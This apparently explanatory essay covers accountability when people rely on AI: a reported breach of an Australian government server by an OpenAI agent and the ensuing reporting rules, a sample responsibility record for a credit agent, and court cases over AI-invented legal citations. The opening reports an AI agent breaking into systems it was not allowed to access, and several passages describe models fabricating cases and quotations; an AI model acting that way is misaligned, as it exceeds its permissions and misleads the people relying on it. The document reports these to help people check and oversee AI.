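OpenAI did have records. By October it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It found the Medicare breach only when it looked back, which suggests that nobody had been reading those records closely enough at the time.

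The Australian side had gaps too. Services Australia staff checked the public inbox once a day, but a report that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government server took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for cyber security across government. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The government was therefore relying on the company whose agent had caused the breach. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said they decide at their own discretion whether to report such incidents.

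The government wants to remove that discretion. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presents compulsory reporting as settled, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027. A legal deadline would make it much harder to wait for all the facts, but each company would still need a named person to meet it, and the government would still need someone to read the report.

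### A responsibility record for the trade-credit agent

The wholesaler can put its own assignments on one page. The names and figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Trade-credit agent, with the settings of 5 January |
| Decides | Approves credit for existing company customers, or passes the application to a person |
| May not decide | Refusals, sole traders, reports to credit agencies, changes to its own limits |
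| Decision owner | Ines Moreau, credit manager, or her deputy Paul Lindt when she is away. Either can stop the agent at once without asking anyone |
| Limits approved by | Karl Brandt, finance director |
| Limits in the order system | 25,000 euros owed per customer and 250,000 euros of new credit a day |
| Approval rule | The probability of payment must exceed the cost of the goods divided by their price |
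| Goes to the reviewer | Files with missing pages, and customers whose orders have doubled in three months |
| Reviewer | Tomas Reil, at most 40 files a day. No answer means no credit |
| Other agents | One approved data supplier, which answers by contract for its own subcontractors |
| Records | Application, output, model version, settings, goods released and what the reviewer saw. Lindt reads 20 random approvals every Friday |
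| Complaints | Sara Holm, whose number is on every message. She can reverse a result and must reply within two working days |
| Notification | Holm tells the people affected within 24 hours of learning of an incident, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Investigation | The internal auditor, who reports to Brandt and had no part in setting up the agent |
| Compensation | Brandt can pay up to 10,000 euros per customer before anyone settles who was at fault |
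| Check for drift | Every quarter, Moreau plants files with known errors and counts how many Reil catches |
| Ends | 30 June, unless Moreau and Brandt sign again |

Under this record, the customer's request for 200,000 euros goes to Moreau, because it is eight times the agent's limit. If she approves it and the customer defaults, Brandt can ask her why. If the agent approves 25,000 euros and that customer defaults, Moreau has to explain the rule and the checks, and Brandt has to explain why he accepted the limit.

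Each person named should read the entry and accept it aloud or in writing, as the doctors do at a change of shift. Holm may point out that she has no access to the customer files, or Reil may say that 40 files would take his whole afternoon. The entry needs an expiry date because people change jobs and providers change models. If nobody signs on 30 June, the order system stops accepting the agent's approvals, and applications go to the credit staff.

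## What a person who relies on AI has to do

Ines Moreau, the credit manager in the wholesaler's responsibility record, has to explain the decisions assigned to her there, and to work in a way that makes it possible to explain them. Lawyers are the best guide to what this involves, because they sign what they file and judges have ruled publicly on what they should have checked.

### Invented cases in court

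Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, the two American lawyers fined in 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented, represented Roberto Mata, who said a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. Schwartz was not admitted to the federal court hearing the claim, so he did the research and wrote the submission, and LoDuca signed it. LoDuca checked the document for style, but he read none of the cases and asked Schwartz nothing about his research, because they had worked together for more than 25 years.

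In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel ordered two lawyers, LoDuca and Schwartz, and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a court filing. LoDuca had good reason to trust Schwartz in general, but he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

Judge Castel found bad faith because of what the lawyers did next. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. LoDuca falsely told the court he was on holiday to get more time. Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first questioned the cases. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that candour, delay and blame-shifting often affect how severe the consequences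 are.

England's High Court considered two similar cases together in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI, and the court could not establish where the cases came from. In the other, a client suing for £89.4 million did his own research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking it. Of the 45 citations submitted in that case, 18 were to decisions that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who received the submission.

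The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the research without AI. The court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators.

Asking an AI system to check the work does not satisfy this duty. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. He filed more false citations after the court warned him, and in February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct.

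*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill, up from about 712 the previous December. New cases may be becoming less frequent. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. In Canada the number is still rising. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) gives 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026. About 83 percent of the Canadian decisions examined involved people without a lawyer. These figures don't measure how often AI research goes wrong, because they leave out errors that no court noticed.

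### What the American Bar Association advises

The American Bar Association (ABA) described lawyers' duties more fully in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. Most of the duties have an obvious equivalent in a credit department.

| Duty | What the ABA expects of a lawyer | Equivalent for the credit manager |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, and verify its output | Find out how the tool performs on similar customers |
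| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it | Find out what the provider does with a customer's accounts before pasting them in |
| Communication | Tell the client about AI use if they ask, or if the output will influence a significant decision | Tell the finance director which parts of the case for approval came from the tool |
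| Candour | Check citations, and correct any false statement made to a court | Correct a wrong figure as soon as she learns of it |
| Supervision | Set clear policies and train staff | Tell staff what they must check, and give them time to do it |
| Fees | Charge only for time actually spent | Ask whether the analyst's fee reflects the work he did |

How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large number of contracts does not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by comparing its summaries with the documents, and found that the summaries were accurate.

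However, a small test can miss errors. If a tool gets 5 percent of contracts wrong, a test on 20 will show no errors about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The lawyer would need to read about 60 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error. Specialised products also need testing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that draw on real databases hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those products have probably changed since, which is a reason to repeat the test.

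### When a human adviser has used AI

Advice bought from a person may have been produced with AI. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the country's employment department, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, on the computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

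Deloitte had to answer for the report because it had sold it as its own work, whether an employee or a model had drafted a particular sentence. Similarly, if the analyst signs an opinion on a customer that a chatbot wrote and gives it to Moreau, the opinion is his, and she can refer the finance director's questions to him.

Moreau has less reason to believe the analyst if he never opened the accounts. LoDuca also relied on a person, and neither he nor that person had read the cases. Moreau should therefore ask the analyst which figures he checked himself and what he compared them with. She should do this before she uses his opinion, because a partial refund of his fee would not cover a 200,000-euro default.

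### Deciding before asking

Moreau can protect her own judgment by writing it down before she opens the chatbot. For example, she might put the chance of payment at 85 percent and note that the customer's largest buyer worries her.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this habit in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it. Taken together, these last three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, cite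 the study as evidence that such designs reduce overreliance but make a tool less convenient.

The results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the system less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the system, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first also doesn't fully protect people from bad advice, since the medical experts who estimated tumour cells before seeing an AI figure still abandoned some correct judgments.

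Deciding first therefore makes most sense for someone who knows the subject and is using a tool whose accuracy is in doubt. If Moreau's tool has predicted defaults better than she has, she should overrule it only when she knows something it doesn't, such as a phone call in which the customer admitted losing its largest buyer. Even if her first estimate doesn't improve the decision, it shows the finance director that she had formed her own view.

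She should also avoid asking for the answer she wants. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that Mata's claim was not too late, then asked for cases to support that argument. Moreau could ask for the best reasons both to refuse the customer and to approve it.

### Checking, recording and disclosing

A source can exist without supporting what a chatbot says about it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from court cases. Of these, 53 percent were invented cases, 26 percent were real cases that the filing described wrongly, and 20 percent were false quotations. Someone who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half the errors. The true share of the other two kinds may be higher, because invented cases are the easiest to detect.

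People can also rely on AI without meaning to, since search engines now put generated answers above their results. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case in 2026, and that the Guardian understood the case came from such an answer. If a chatbot tells Moreau that a customer has no loans due this year, she needs to read the note on loans in the accounts.

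The English cases show why she should also keep a record. In the housing case, a paralegal at the law centre had emailed the council, dismissing the fake citations as "cosmetic errors". The email appeared to be her own until internal notes and messages showed that the barrister had drafted it and a supervising solicitor had told her to send it. The High Court found the paralegal blameless. In the £89.4 million case, nobody had noted what another barrister advised, so the court was left with a dispute about it. The trainee barrister had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice and could not show where the cases came from.

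Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Mittal and colleagues found that experienced users of AI agents often did not recall the variety of failures they had met until the researchers described specific ones. Moreau's record can be short, listing only what she asked, what the tool answered, which sources she opened, and what she relied on and why.

People may trust her less if she tells them she used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell further when the person was found out than when they admitted it, so saying nothing is risky. A specific statement is more useful than a general one. The finance director knows what he can rely on if she writes "The chatbot summarised the cash flow, and I compared its figures with the accounts", but he has to guess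 if she writes "AI assisted with this document".

### Asking a colleague to share responsibility

Moreau may want a person to check the tool's work. She could send her colleague this message:

> The AI summary says Halder is in good shape and I'm inclined to give them the credit. Does that sound right to you?

If he answers "Sounds fine", he has taken on as little as he did over lunch. A better request would be:

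> I have to decide by Thursday whether to give Halder 200,000 euros of credit. According to the AI summary, no loans fall due before June. Could you read the loan notes in the attached accounts yourself, without an AI tool, and tell me by noon on Wednesday whether that is true and which pages you used? I would record that you checked this point and show the record to Karl Brandt. I remain responsible for the decision and everything else in the file. Please reply "I'll check the loans" if you accept, or tell me if you don't have the time or the knowledge.

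Responsibility for the check passes from Moreau to her colleague only when he accepts it, as with pilots exchanging the controls. Brandt can then ask him how he read the loan notes, and he has to explain himself if he misses a loan due in April. If he doesn't reply, Moreau still has to do the check. She may also need his manager's agreement, since the check would take time from his own work.

### When there is no time to check

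Some employees have to use a tool but don't have enough time to check it. Suppose a company tells a credit clerk to approve 120 files a day using an agent's recommendations. He needs five minutes to read each set of accounts, which comes to ten hours of work, and he has six. He could write to his manager:

> You have asked me to approve 120 files a day. I can properly check 72 in six hours. I suggest I check the 72 largest and mark the other 48 "not reviewed". Please confirm this by Friday, or tell me who will decide on those 48.

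The note gives the manager a choice and attaches her name to it. She could more easily ignore a note that only complained of overwork.

A person who relies on AI should refuse to record a check he has not made. If his manager tells him to mark all 120 files as reviewed when he has not reviewed 48 of them, his earlier note would explain why he was in a hurry, but it would not excuse the 48 false statements. He should also refuse to delete records or to write reasons for a decision that were never his. A lawyer or an accountant must also refuse to sign work that does not meet professional standards.

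Courts take pressure into account but do not treat it as a defence. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case about a brief with false authorities. One of the three lawyers said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two. In England, the High Court did not start contempt proceedings against the trainee barrister, partly because she was inexperienced. The court also asked the regulator to look at how her chambers had supervised her, and said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures against misuse of AI.

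An employee who refuses can still lose their job. Many countries protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a complaint about workload may not qualify. An employee who expects to be dismissed should talk to a union or an employment lawyer before refusing, if there is time. In the meantime, marking files honestly is less risky than openly refusing, and the manager would have to give a written order to stop it.

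### Decisions about health and money

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a pension usually doesn't have to satisfy a finance director, and she bears most of the consequences herself. She also tends to know less about the subject than Moreau knows about credit, so her own first opinion may be worth little.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. AI models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who relied on whatever they would normally use at home. Participants often left out details that the models needed. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a person with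 a health problem would do well to write down all her symptoms, when they began and what medicines she takes before she asks a chatbot. If she has chest pain, she should call an ambulance instead.

Checking the source works well for financial advice because the relevant documents are often public. If a chatbot recommends moving 50,000 euros from a fund that charges 0.2 percent a year to one that charges 1.2 percent, the official fee documents will show that the move adds about 500 euros a year in fees. They won't show whether the second fund suits the investor. In Britain, someone who gets bad advice from an authorised financial adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the adviser to pay compensation, but someone who follows a general-purpose chatbot usually has no adviser to complain about.

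Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI and found them more willing to delegate travel and communication than physical or mental health. Participants often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while a person made the final decision. These preferences don't show where AI is safe to use. But a wrongly booked hotel is usually easier to correct than a wrong dose of medicine, so it makes sense to take a chatbot's answer about changing a dose to a doctor or pharmacist and ask them to make the decision, since they will be accountable for it.
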